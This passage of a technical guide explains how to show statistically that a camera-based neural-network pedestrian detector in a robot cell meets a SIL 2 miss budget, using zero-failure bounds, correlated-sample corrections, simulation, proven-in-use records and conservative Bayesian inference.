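SMIRK's team used three of its eight simulated pedestrian figures in the development data, two in the developers' own test data, and the other three, including the child and the construction worker, in the final verification data. When splitting the development data into training and validation sets, the team kept images from the same sequence together so that near-identical images could not end up in both. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network led the verification.

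The cell's developer should likewise divide the data by person and by recording day. If the same worker in the same overalls appears in both training and test images, a good result may show only that the network fits that worker.

Reusing a test set destroys its independence more gradually. Willers and colleagues observe that labelled data are expensive and that developers tend to continue training until the network reaches its goal on the test data. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions whose true miss rates are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 64 per cent. Someone outside the development team should therefore keep the final test set and use it only once.

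Choosing a threshold uses up data in the same way. If a developer sets it as Feifel and colleagues did, so that the detector misses as few nearby pedestrians as possible, the absence of misses in that data results from the choice and doesn't show that the detector will find other people. The developer needs fresh data to measure the miss rate at that threshold.

If an annotator overlooks the same half-hidden worker as the network, the miss is not counted. If this happened in one entry in 10,000, the uncounted misses alone would be 400 times the miss budget of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per entry. Staged entries avoid this problem because the tester records who crossed the edge of the zone and when, so nobody has to find the person in the picture.

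### What coverage can and cannot show

Six postures, four clothing groups, three background colours, three light levels, three directions of approach and the presence or absence of a load give 1,296 combinations. Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every two values of different factors occur together in at least one test. This takes at least 24 tests here, one for each combination of posture and clothing group.

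Pairwise testing assumes that no more than two factors combine to cause a miss. The worker who scored 0.31 was kneeling, wore grey overalls and was next to a grey crate. A pairwise test set includes every pair of these conditions but may never include all three together. Covering every triple takes at least 72 tests. Annex C of TR 5469 suggests pairwise coverage for medium requirements. For high requirements, it leaves the developer to decide on stricter coverage, such as triples.

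SMIRK's team used a pairwise tool to reduce 2,430 combinations to 25 driving scenarios. Six pedestrian figures and five crossing angles form 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot include them all. For example, no scenario has a construction worker walking straight towards the car. A developer who relies on such a tool should count the pairs it covers.

Even complete coverage does not give a miss rate, because it ignores how often each situation occurs. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one with the opposite mix measures 86 per cent. At the actual ratio in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Wiesbrock therefore assigns a probability to each class of situation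 in the operating domain, using driverless trains as the example, and draws test cases in those proportions. Ideally, the classes are fine enough that the failure rate is about uniform within each, but he concedes that this is hardly possible to achieve systematically.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the detector misses a share p of all entries, and the test consists of n independent entries that are representative of the real ones. The probability that the test ends without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which a clean result would still have a probability of 5 per cent:

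(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A test of 3,000 entries with no misses therefore supports a miss rate below one in 1,000. The cell's budget requires n = 3 / (2.5 × 10⁻⁷), or 12 million entries.

| Miss rate to show | Entries with no miss | Entries with one miss | Duration of the clean test in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 473 | 9 days |
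| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 months |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 120,000 | 190,000 | 10 years |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 million | 1.9 million | 100 years |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 19 million | 1,000 years |

Even if the entries are staged at 20 seconds each, 12 million of them take more than seven years of testing day and night. A thousand cells would collect as many in a year of normal operation, but only after they had been put into use.

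The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true miss rate were at or above the limit, no more than one such test in 20 would end without a miss. The probability that the miss rate is below the limit need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test. According to clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469, statistics provide no hard upper limit for the error rate, only a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs, and only if the test data are similar enough to those in operation.

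A detector that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail the test. One with half the permitted miss rate would miss 1.5 people on average in 12 million entries, and would have only a 22 per cent chance of missing no one. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a detector needs a miss rate almost 60 times lower than the limit.

The IET guide therefore says testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate the integrity levels in the safety standards. It suggests applying the existing standards to every part that allows it and finding equivalent principles for the rest. If that fails, it suggests keeping the AI out of safety functions. Safety engineers have never relied on testing alone for conventional software either, but they also use design reviews and traceable requirements, which are largely unavailable for a trained network.

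### What one miss does to the bound

If the detector misses one person in the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. With two misses it becomes 6.3, and with three it becomes 7.8. After one miss in 12 million entries, the bound is 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the budget, and the developer needs another seven million entries without a miss to bring it back within budget.

Testers have to decide on such an extension before they start. If the plan accepts either no misses in 12 million entries or one in 19 million, a detector exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and the probability of wrongly passing it rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. A developer who wants to allow for one miss can plan 19 million entries from the beginning.

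The developer should also find out why the detector missed the person. If it was because the person was kneeling and wearing grey overalls, retraining may help, but the test count then starts again for the new weights.

### Why a million images are not a million trials

A detector's misses of the same person are correlated, so a test has fewer independent trials than images. Suppose 500 people walk through the cell, the camera takes 2,000 images of each, and the detector misses nobody in any image. If the million images were independent, 3/n would give a miss rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the person alone determined the outcome, the test would consist of 500 trials and support only a miss rate below 0.6 per cent, a bound 2,000 times higher.

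The effective number of trials lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate it as N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where N is the number of images, m the number per person, and ρ the correlation between images of the same person. With a correlation of only 0.1, the million images are equivalent to about 5,000 independent trials. Also, if one person in 10,000 is someone the detector always misses, a group of 500 will include no such person 95 per cent of the time.

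SMIRK's misses were strongly clustered. Its camera also takes 10 images a second, and its detector missed 0.17 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres, counted per image. If these misses were independent, about three in 100,000 groups of five consecutive images would contain more than one miss. The team measured 240 in 100,000 (0.24 per cent), 80 times as many.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* uses a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxiing operation and calculates the failure probability for an operation from a single hit probability per image. Images are much easier to collect than the 15,000 failure-free taxi operations needed under the 3/n rule, but the calculation is correct only if misses do not cluster.

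Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how the choice of statistical unit affects test results. They set a confidence threshold for a laser-based car detector under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether the share of false detections stayed within a limit under another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they treated every measurement as independent, but only five did when they treated each continuous recording as one unit. They consider five the correct count unless someone shows that the measurements are independent.

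### What published tests could show

The last column of the table below gives the lowest error rate that each data set could support at 95 per cent confidence if the test had no errors. The real tests contained errors, so the values are best cases.

| Test | Size | Independent units | Lowest error rate it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK, developers' own test | 139,526 images | 1,232 scenarios with pedestrians | 0.24% |
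| The same, counted by pedestrian figure | 139,526 images | 2 figures | 78% |
| Feifel and colleagues, nearby pedestrians | 348 people | 348 at most | 0.86% |
| Patel and Jung, nuScenes road data | 6,019 measurements | 150 recordings | 2% |
| Patel and Jung, KITTI road data | 3,769 measurements | 45 recordings | 6.4% |

SMIRK's detector missed the pedestrian in 191 of the 135,139 images that contained one. Within 50 metres it missed about 0.3 per cent, far below the 7 per cent that the project permitted. The team added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, which reduced false detections from 711 to 20 but increased misses to 212. The limit of 7 per cent per image would be useless as a safety limit for the cell, because *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* adapted its requirements from earlier research and did not calculate them from a PFH.

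Neither these tests nor the Fraunhofer IKS test with ceiling cameras could show a miss rate within a factor of 1,000 of the cell's budget. The main obstacle is that the tests had too few independent people and recordings, which even a perfect detector would not change.

### Testing rare and dangerous situations more often

A crawling person may appear once in thousands of entries, so a representative test contains very few such cases. Clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469 therefore recommends including rare events with severe consequences more often, in proportion to their risk. SMIRK's data follow a similar idea. Men make up 39 per cent of the Swedish population but 57 per cent of those in fatal pedestrian accidents, and the team made half of its simulated pedestrians men.

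Willers and colleagues warn that a test result carries over to operation only if both draw on the same distribution, which added rare cases alter. The developer can correct for this by testing each group separately and weighting the results by how often the group occurs:

p = w × p(rare) + (1 − w) × p(common)

Suppose one entry in 1,000 involves someone kneeling or crawling (w = 0.001), and the developer allots half the miss budget to this group. The detector's miss rate for the group may then be as high as 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. A test of 24,000 staged entries without a miss is enough to show that the rate is no higher. A representative test would need 24 million entries to include that many kneeling and crawling people.

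The other half of the budget covers everyone else, and showing a miss rate below 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for them takes 24 million entries without a miss. Oversampling therefore cuts the number of entries needed for the difficult cases by a factor of a thousand but does not shorten the whole test. It saves effort overall only if a separate argument covers the ordinary cases, for instance that a second device reliably stops the robot for anyone standing upright.

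The weights also need evidence. If the developer observes the cell for a month and counts 960 entries, none by a crawling person, the share of such entries could still be 0.3 per cent by the same 3/n rule. That is three times the assumed value and would triple the rare group's contribution to the miss rate.

Testing each condition separately creates another statistical problem when the developer claims the detector only for the conditions that pass. If ten conditions are all exactly at the limit, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass by luck. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results the argument relies on. For the cell's limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in each listed condition, this raises the number of clean entries needed per condition from 1.2 million to 2.1 million.

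The architecture can reduce the testing burden much more. If a scanner covers all but 1 per cent of entries, the limit for the network is one miss in 40,000. Showing this takes 120,000 entries beside a moving pallet without a miss, which is 28 days of round-the-clock testing at 20 seconds per entry. With 400 participants, each would have to enter 300 times and keep changing clothes, loads and routes for the entries to be even roughly independent.

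### Simulation and synthetic images

A simulator can place a person under a falling load without hurting anyone, and it supplies perfect labels. Running the detector on 12 million simulated entries of three images each, at 0.05 seconds per image, would take about three weeks on one computer, plus the time to generate the images.

A simulation's catalogue of human figures limits the variety of people it can show. SMIRK's 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenarios use eight human figures. The catalogue has no female construction workers, and all its children are boys. Changing the walking speed and the angle produces more images of the same bodies in the same clothes.

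Before simulator results are used for approval, TR 5469 requires the developer to show that the simulator fits its purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, calculates correctly and reproduces real measurements. For the cell, this would mean staging real entries, recreating each one in the simulator and comparing the detector's scores on the real and simulated versions. If the scores agree for upright people but differ for crawling ones, the simulated miss rate for crawling people cannot be relied on.

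Such a comparison can check only the real entries. After 3,000 of them without a miss, the developer knows that the real miss rate is below 10⁻³. Any lower value from the simulator depends on the assumption that the simulator also reproduces causes of misses too rare to appear among the 3,000. SMIRK cannot help judge this assumption, because it runs in simulation and its results apply to simulated roads.

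In Patel and Jung's tests on real recordings, the same threshold gave 9 per cent false detections in clear weather and 17 per cent in rain. The usual quality score, which measures how well the detector's confidence separates correct from false detections, rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856, so it did not reveal the problem. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause. A change from generated to real images is probably larger than one from dry to wet roads, so simulation is better suited to finding weaknesses than to proving a low miss rate.

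### Robustness tests and formal proofs

Criterion (d), stability, is comparatively easy to test because it needs no additional people or labels. The developer slightly darkens or blurs existing images and checks whether the decision changes. If a worker's score falls from 0.52 to 0.47, below the detection threshold, when the image is 5 per cent darker, the detector found that worker only by luck. These tests reveal only instability, so a detector that misses the same kneeling worker in every variation would still pass.

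Formal verification proves a property for all images within a stated range, instead of testing a sample of them. Suppose a tiny network computes the score 2a − 3b + 0.1 from two brightness values, a and b. If a lies between 0.58 and 0.62 and b between 0.18 and 0.22, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.58 − 3 × 0.22 + 0.1 = 0.6. The score therefore exceeds a threshold of 0.5 for every combination in that range.

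In a larger network, the ranges widen with each layer until the calculated lowest score is too low to prove anything. Many neurons output zero below a certain input and respond above it, and an exact calculation has to consider both cases for each of them. Twenty such neurons allow up to about a million combinations, and 300 allow up to about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can exclude most combinations early, which makes proofs feasible for small networks. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters and processes over a million input values per image. TR 5469 calls extending such guarantees to large networks an unsolved challenge, although its Annex C lists formally checked robust training among the measures for high requirements.

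A proof of this kind covers small changes to a known image. It can show that no slight change in brightness will make the detector miss the worker in that image, but it does not apply to the next worker who comes in. A formal statement about all people would need a mathematical definition of a person, which does not exist.

### Testing the installed machine

A test in the developer's hall is weak evidence of how the detector will perform in a factory with different light, floors and clothing. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson achieved an accuracy of up to 97 per cent with their camera-controlled gate, but they tested it with few people in one controlled setting and note that this limits how far the result generalises. At the customer's site, 299 staged entries without a miss would show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate there is below 1 per cent. This limit is far above the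 budget, but the test takes only about five hours at one minute per entry and would reveal a badly placed lamp or a floor that causes the network to miss people.

Testing the whole machine can also reveal faults that testing the network cannot. The SMIRK team ran its 25 pedestrian scenarios, and 13 more with objects such as cubes and cones, on the complete simulated car. They repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent in the numerical settings. They recorded when braking began, how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was moving in any collision. They also found that some detections counted as wrong because the box was too large or too small would have triggered braking correctly.

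To test the cell, testers can move a mannequin on a trolley across the edge of the zone at 1.6 metres per second while the robot runs at full speed with its heaviest load. They must first confirm that the network detects the mannequin as reliably as it detects a person. They then check whether the output switches off within 0.3 seconds and the robot stops within another 0.5 seconds, at several points along the opening and with pallets in different positions. They also cover the lens, unplug the camera, feed in a frozen image, turn the camera aside and try to reset the robot from inside the zone.

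TR 5469 recommends repeating such a final test of the stopping function and evaluating the results statistically. The tests of human detection, however, need a large database whose size depends on the target failure rate. If the robot stops correctly in all 59 of 59 runs, the failure rate is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This many runs is enough to find a zone with the wrong coordinates or a controller that reacts too slowly, because such faults affect almost every run.

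## Using field experience as proof

Showing that the detector meets the cell's miss budget takes 12 million entries without a miss, far more than anyone will stage. Machines in daily use collect entries anyway, so a manufacturer with detectors in many factories may want to offer their record as proof. The safety standards have a route for this, called proven in use. It suits a software library or an operating system better than a learned detector, although good record-keeping can fix some of its weaknesses.

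### What the standard demands

Under IEC 61508, a developer normally shows that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults by following the standard's requirements throughout development (route 1S). Route 2S, proven in use, is for components that were developed differently but have a long operating history.

Clause 7.4.10 of IEC 61508-2:2010 sets the conditions for using field experience as proof. The component must have a clearly restricted and specified function. The manufacturer must document the operating experience of one specific configuration and show that dangerous systematic faults are improbable enough for the required SIL. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and any difference requires an impact analysis. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, points out that the clause doesn't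 explain which differences might have an impact. Its own suggestions include "a different spread of input variables", which for a learned detector would include new overalls or a new lamp.

Annex D of Part 7 gives the statistics for software that already exists. Its opening, quoted in Ladkin's talk *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2016), describes the approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems, library modules and compilers. In the paper behind the talk, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) call the annex's information sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a SIL. This generally fails because the records don't meet the conditions the mathematics requires. Each demand must be independent of earlier ones, the probability of failure must stay constant,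 and someone must notice every failure.

A detector with fixed weights meets one of these conditions better than an operating system does. An operating system keeps information in memory from start-up to shutdown, so a run of several months may count as only one trial. The detector evaluates each image separately, and even a voting rule uses only the last few images, so an entry can count as a trial.

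In the third edition, the annex has new wording, explanations and examples for proven in use, which IEC (2026) lists among the significant changes to Part 7. That part went to its final vote with the other parts. The route isn't in the corresponding list for Part 2. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post on a mailing list for system safety engineers, explains why the committees wanted a revision. The German national committee considered the 2010 criteria inappropriate, and most of those involved thought it implausible that companies would have enough data of the necessary quality, even for SIL 2.

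### Failure-free hours for each SIL

The required hours follow from the 3/n rule, with hours in place of entries. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a component fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer needs three million hours without a dangerous failure. At 99 per cent confidence, it needs 4.6 million.

Ladkin and Littlewood calculate with the upper limit of each PFH band. Annex D uses the lower limit, so its figures are ten times higher.

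| SIL | Upper PFH limit | Hours at 95% confidence | Hours at 99% confidence | Annex D, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

Analog Devices suggests that the figures may be stricter because a component is only part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the limit.

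Suppose a manufacturer has 100 cells like the example, each running 4,000 hours a year. Together they run 400,000 hours a year and would need 7.5 years to support the SIL 2 limit. The detector is allowed only half of that limit, so it would need six million hours, or 15 years. At two entries an hour, that is the 12 million entries mentioned earlier. Using the figure from Annex D, the cells would need 75 years.

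One miss during that period extends the 15 years to almost 24. According to Analog Devices, some engineers regard any systematic failure as unacceptable. On that view, the manufacturer would have to remove the cause of the miss and start counting again.

### Keeping the version unchanged

A field record applies only to the configuration that produced it, and retraining the network creates a new configuration. Few manufacturers will leave a detector unchanged for 15 years, because they will want to correct the misses they learn about and the camera model will probably go out of production. The introduction to TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement makes a model behave differently from the version its developers tested, and so undermines the earlier verification.

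A fix may also introduce a new fault of any severity, and only long operation without failure gives confidence that it hasn't (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). The paper also shows that reliability improves more and more slowly with repeated fixing. In one command and control system, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Early fixes remove the faults that show up often and leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

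The best remedy is to release new versions rarely and store the images of every entry. The developer can then run a new version on the stored images, which takes about three weeks of computing for 12 million entries. This works because the images of someone crossing the edge don't depend on which version was running. But the developer must keep the archive out of the training data, and a new camera makes the old images less relevant. Even if the new version makes no errors on the archive, that result is only evidence for an assessor to weigh.

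### Moving to a new site

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the new use must be literally identical to the distribution in the record. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, one that never occurs in the record. If that combination occurs now and then at a new customer's site, the software will fail there, even though the inputs match the record in every other respect. In another case, the developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

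For a learned detector, a grey floor or a hooded winter jacket could play the role of the maintenance mode. If the site alone determined whether the detector works, a record from 100 factories would amount to 100 trials, however many hours it covered. A record with no failures would then show only that the detector fails at fewer than 3 per cent of sites.

A manufacturer cannot show that two factories have identical inputs, but it can break the claim into smaller ones. *CUBICS* (2026), a method developed for automated driving, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and updates the confidence in each as evidence accumulates. In the cell, the situations might be combinations of posture, clothing and light. At a new site where more people kneel, the failure probability for kneeling would carry more weight, but that estimate may rest on few entries and so be poor.

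This repair covers only differences that somebody has listed. The manufacturer should also run the detector at the new site for a while before anyone relies on it. Three months would expose a site where the detector works badly, but is far too short to show that it meets the budget.

### Noticing every miss

Suppose the detector misses a worker who steps in, straightens a pallet and leaves while the robot is busy at the far end. Nobody is hurt, the worker may not realise that the robot should have stopped, and the hour is recorded as free of failures.

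The statistics depend directly on the share of misses that someone notices. If this share is d, a clean record of n entries supports only the limit

p < 3 / (d × n)

If only one miss in 100 is noticed over 12 million entries, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the budget. Accident reports alone could easily capture only one miss in 100, or fewer. Analog Devices adds that people are used to tolerating software glitches, and that redundancy elsewhere in a system can hide failures.

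Shadow operation is the most effective remedy. A certified laser scanner controls the robot, while the detector runs beside it without affecting the machine. Whenever the scanner responds and the detector has not reported a person within 0.3 seconds, a program saves the images. A reviewer then decides whether they show a pallet, which the detector was right to ignore, or a person it missed. At 30 pallets per cell a day, 100 cells produce 3,000 cases daily, and reviewing them at ten seconds each takes one person a full working day.

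The reviewer does not have to find every miss. If they find nine out of ten, d is 0.9 and the required number of entries rises by only 11 per cent. But, as with annotators, if the reviewer shares a blind spot with the network, d is zero for the people in that blind spot. The scanner can have a blind spot too. If a pallet has already triggered it, it gives no separate signal for a person walking alongside, so the reviewer has to look at the whole passage.

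Shadow operation also avoids a difficulty that Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss for safety monitors in cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Once a monitor has made a car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. A detector in shadow operation doesn't affect what the machine does, and the images show whether the detector was right. Salako and Muhammad also recommend storing the software version and operating conditions with each decision, which lets analysts sort the record by situation later.

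However, the scanner affects how people behave. The robot now stops for every pallet, so workers get used to walking in with one. Once the detector takes over and the robot keeps moving, they may enter at different times and in different ways. The record therefore reflects the old habits, so the developer should continue logging after the changeover.

### Counting entries instead of hours

A detector can miss a person only when someone enters the cell. If each of the 100 cells were entered once per 16-hour day, three million hours would contain 187,500 entries, and a record with no misses would support a miss rate below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per entry. In a cell with two entries an hour, that bound corresponds to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour. This is 32 times the SIL 2 limit, even though the same record would appear to prove SIL 2 if only the hours were counted.

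The manufacturer should therefore count entries and convert the result to hours only for a known entry rate. Cameras at factory gates where 100 people pass every hour would collect data faster. A hundred of them would record 40 million passages a year, but nearly all would show upright people walking through a gate, with no one kneeling beside a pallet.

A better architecture does not shorten the wait either. With a scanner that is muted for 1 per cent of entries, the network needs only 120,000 clean entries during muting, but the 100 cells have only 8,000 such entries a year, so collecting them still takes 15 years. The architecture makes the limit looser and the relevant entries rarer by the same factor. It helps only because a developer can stage 120,000 entries but not 12 million.

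### The limits described in 1993

Two papers from 1993 set out how little failure-free operation can prove. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no earlier opinion should believe about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and an observer needs to have seen a million failure-free hours to give the same odds for the next million. To reach those odds for a million hours after testing for only 1,000, the observer must have believed before the test that the program was that reliable.

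In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long aircraft software would have to be tested to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. The expected test would last more than a million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. Developers who test the software, repair it and extrapolate the improvement do no better. In six programs, finding the last fault that mattered would have taken at least 45,000 years.

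Both papers aimed at stricter requirements than the cell's. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that limits of 10⁻⁹ for some safety-critical systems prompted their work. Butler and Finelli call rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate", a range that includes SIL 2. They also found that testing can be feasible for a system with few demands if each test is quick. With one demand a day and a tenth of a second per test, even the aircraft requirement takes only 1.3 years of testing.

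The cell's detector is a system of this kind, with two demands an hour and 0.15 seconds of computing for each. The number of real people entering the cell limits how much field evidence it can gather. Under the 1993 arguments, field evidence for SIL 2 therefore remains possible, but it can't be collected before the first sale or from a small fleet.

### Combining the record with earlier evidence

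Littlewood and Strigini left one option, which is to start with a well-founded belief that the system is reliable. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that belief with field experience without assuming more than the evidence supports.

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate before the field data come in. Nobody can justify such a complete curve for a detector. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most ε". Their method searches all the priors that agree with this statement for the one that yields the least confidence in the claim. If there have been no failures, this worst case has only two possibilities. With probability θ, the detector just meets the goal ε, and otherwise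 it is just worse than the claimed limit p. After n entries without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is within p is

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For the cell, p is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose the developer aimed for a tenth of that, so ε is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The table gives the clean entries needed for 95 per cent confidence and how long 100 cells take to collect them.

| Prior confidence θ in the goal | Clean entries needed | Time with 100 cells |
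|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | None |
| 90% | 3.3 million | 4 years |
| 56% | 12 million | 15 years |
| 50% | 13 million | 16 years |
| 10% | 23 million | 29 years |

A strong prior cuts the time needed from 15 years to four. With a prior below about 56 per cent, the method requires more time than the 3/n rule, because it gives doubts about the system as much weight as confidence in it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that these cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. The method with a prior requires 69 million if the prior is 90 per cent and 476 million if it is 10 per cent.

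The argument then depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. A test of 3,000 entries with no misses supports a miss rate of 10⁻³, 40,000 times the goal. A developer might instead cite the track record of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule that a method that has succeeded n times out of n will succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful detectors would give the required 90 per cent, but each would have needed 120 million entries without a miss to show that it met the goal.

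Zhao and colleagues base their strong prior largely on simple safety channels without machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary means. In the cell, that channel would be the laser scanner. The prior is therefore easier to justify for the scanner and detector combined than for the moments when the detector works alone.

After a single failure, an assessor who began with strong confidence in the system can need more evidence than one who began with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. After one death, the 90 per cent prior requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, while the uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. This is because the worst case assumes that a good system would hardly ever fail, so a failure suggests a bad one. Salako and Muhammad extend the calculation to false alarms and missed detections together.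 If the assessor has stated a lower limit only for the total error rate, one error of a known type can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. If the log doesn't record the type of error, the same calculation allows confidence to recover, which is dangerously optimistic because having less information should not increase confidence. The developer should log false alarms and missed detections separately and justify a lower limit for each rate in advance, so that confidence can recover after a finite amount of successful operation.

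Correlated entries also weaken field experience as proof. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. Conservative confidence then grows more slowly as failure-free tests accumulate, reaches a maximum, and falls towards zero. Long failure-free stretches would also occur if failures were rare but clustered, as when a detector repeatedly misses one particular person.

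The assessor can also use the method to give partial credit for evidence from an older version or another site. To do so, the assessor states a confidence φ that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has passed 3.3 million entries, and the assessor was 90 per cent confident that it met its goal. If φ is 99 per cent, the new version needs about one million clean entries of its own. If φ is 90 per cent, it needs 5.8 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor is relying on a comparison with the old version instead of on a direct belief in the new one.

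*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much winter driving evidence counts towards summer driving for an unchanged car in the same city. With φ at 90 per cent, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios added progressively less. The paper's limit of one failure in 1,000 scenarios is far looser than the cell's, and summer was the easier season. A manufacturer that moves a detector from a bright factory to a dim one could not claim even this much.

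### What the mileage of driverless cars shows

Driverless cars have by far the largest field record of learned perception around people. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They had about three serious or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had 58. An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

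At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles come to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the SIL 2 band. This is strong evidence that a system built around learned perception can be very safe, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the perception itself. The figure counts crashes, regardless of fault, not how often the software overlooked a person. A car that recognises a pedestrian a second late may still brake in time, or the pedestrian may step back, whereas in the robot cell a detection after 0.3 seconds counts as a miss. The cars also combine cameras with radar and laser sensors, so one sensor may detect a person another misses.

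Waymo's record meets some premises of proven in use better than others. American rules require Waymo to report even minor crashes, so failures go unnoticed far less often than in a factory. The software version was not constant, however, because the miles span many releases, each of which Waymo approves separately. The sites are also limited. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. Even a change of city can matter. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, while Waymo's own figures for the city show 84 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Which crashes the analysts count may explain the difference, but a manufacturer moving a detector between factories has much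 less data to settle such a question.

A robotaxi is also compared with human drivers, who have many accidents, so it can be far from perfect and still be an improvement, whereas the cell's detector has to perform as well as a laser scanner.

Waymo decides before a release whether it is safe enough, using a safety case rather than its mileage, and afterwards uses crash statistics to check whether the process worked. A cell manufacturer can use shadow records in the same way. If one year of records from 100 cells, about 800,000 entries, contained no misses, it would show a miss rate below 4 × 10⁻⁶. That limit is still 15 times the budget, but any miss would give the developer a real case to investigate before the detector controls a robot.

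## Independent assessment, legal approval and later changes

After the tests, the developer of the robot cell must submit the safety function to an assessor who had no part in the work. In this step, which IEC 61508 calls functional safety assessment, the assessor judges whether the function reaches SIL 2 and accepts it, accepts it under conditions or rejects it. European law has a separate approval procedure that only partly overlaps with this assessment. A machine can carry a CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU law, even if no outsider has examined its safety software.

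### What the assessor receives and checks

An assessor mostly reads documents, chooses samples and follows each sample from the hazard analysis to the test result, rather than redoing the developer's work.

| Document | Content for the robot cell | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety plan | Who does what at each stage and who may approve changes | Whether the people who trained the detector also had access to the final test set |
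| Requirement | Zone, time limits, operating domain, miss limits | Whether every hazard leads to a requirement and every requirement to a test |
| Data records | Origin, person, recording day and labels of each image | Whether anyone appears in both training and test data |
| Training record | Code, settings, random starting values, final weights | Whether the machine contains the weights that the testers used |
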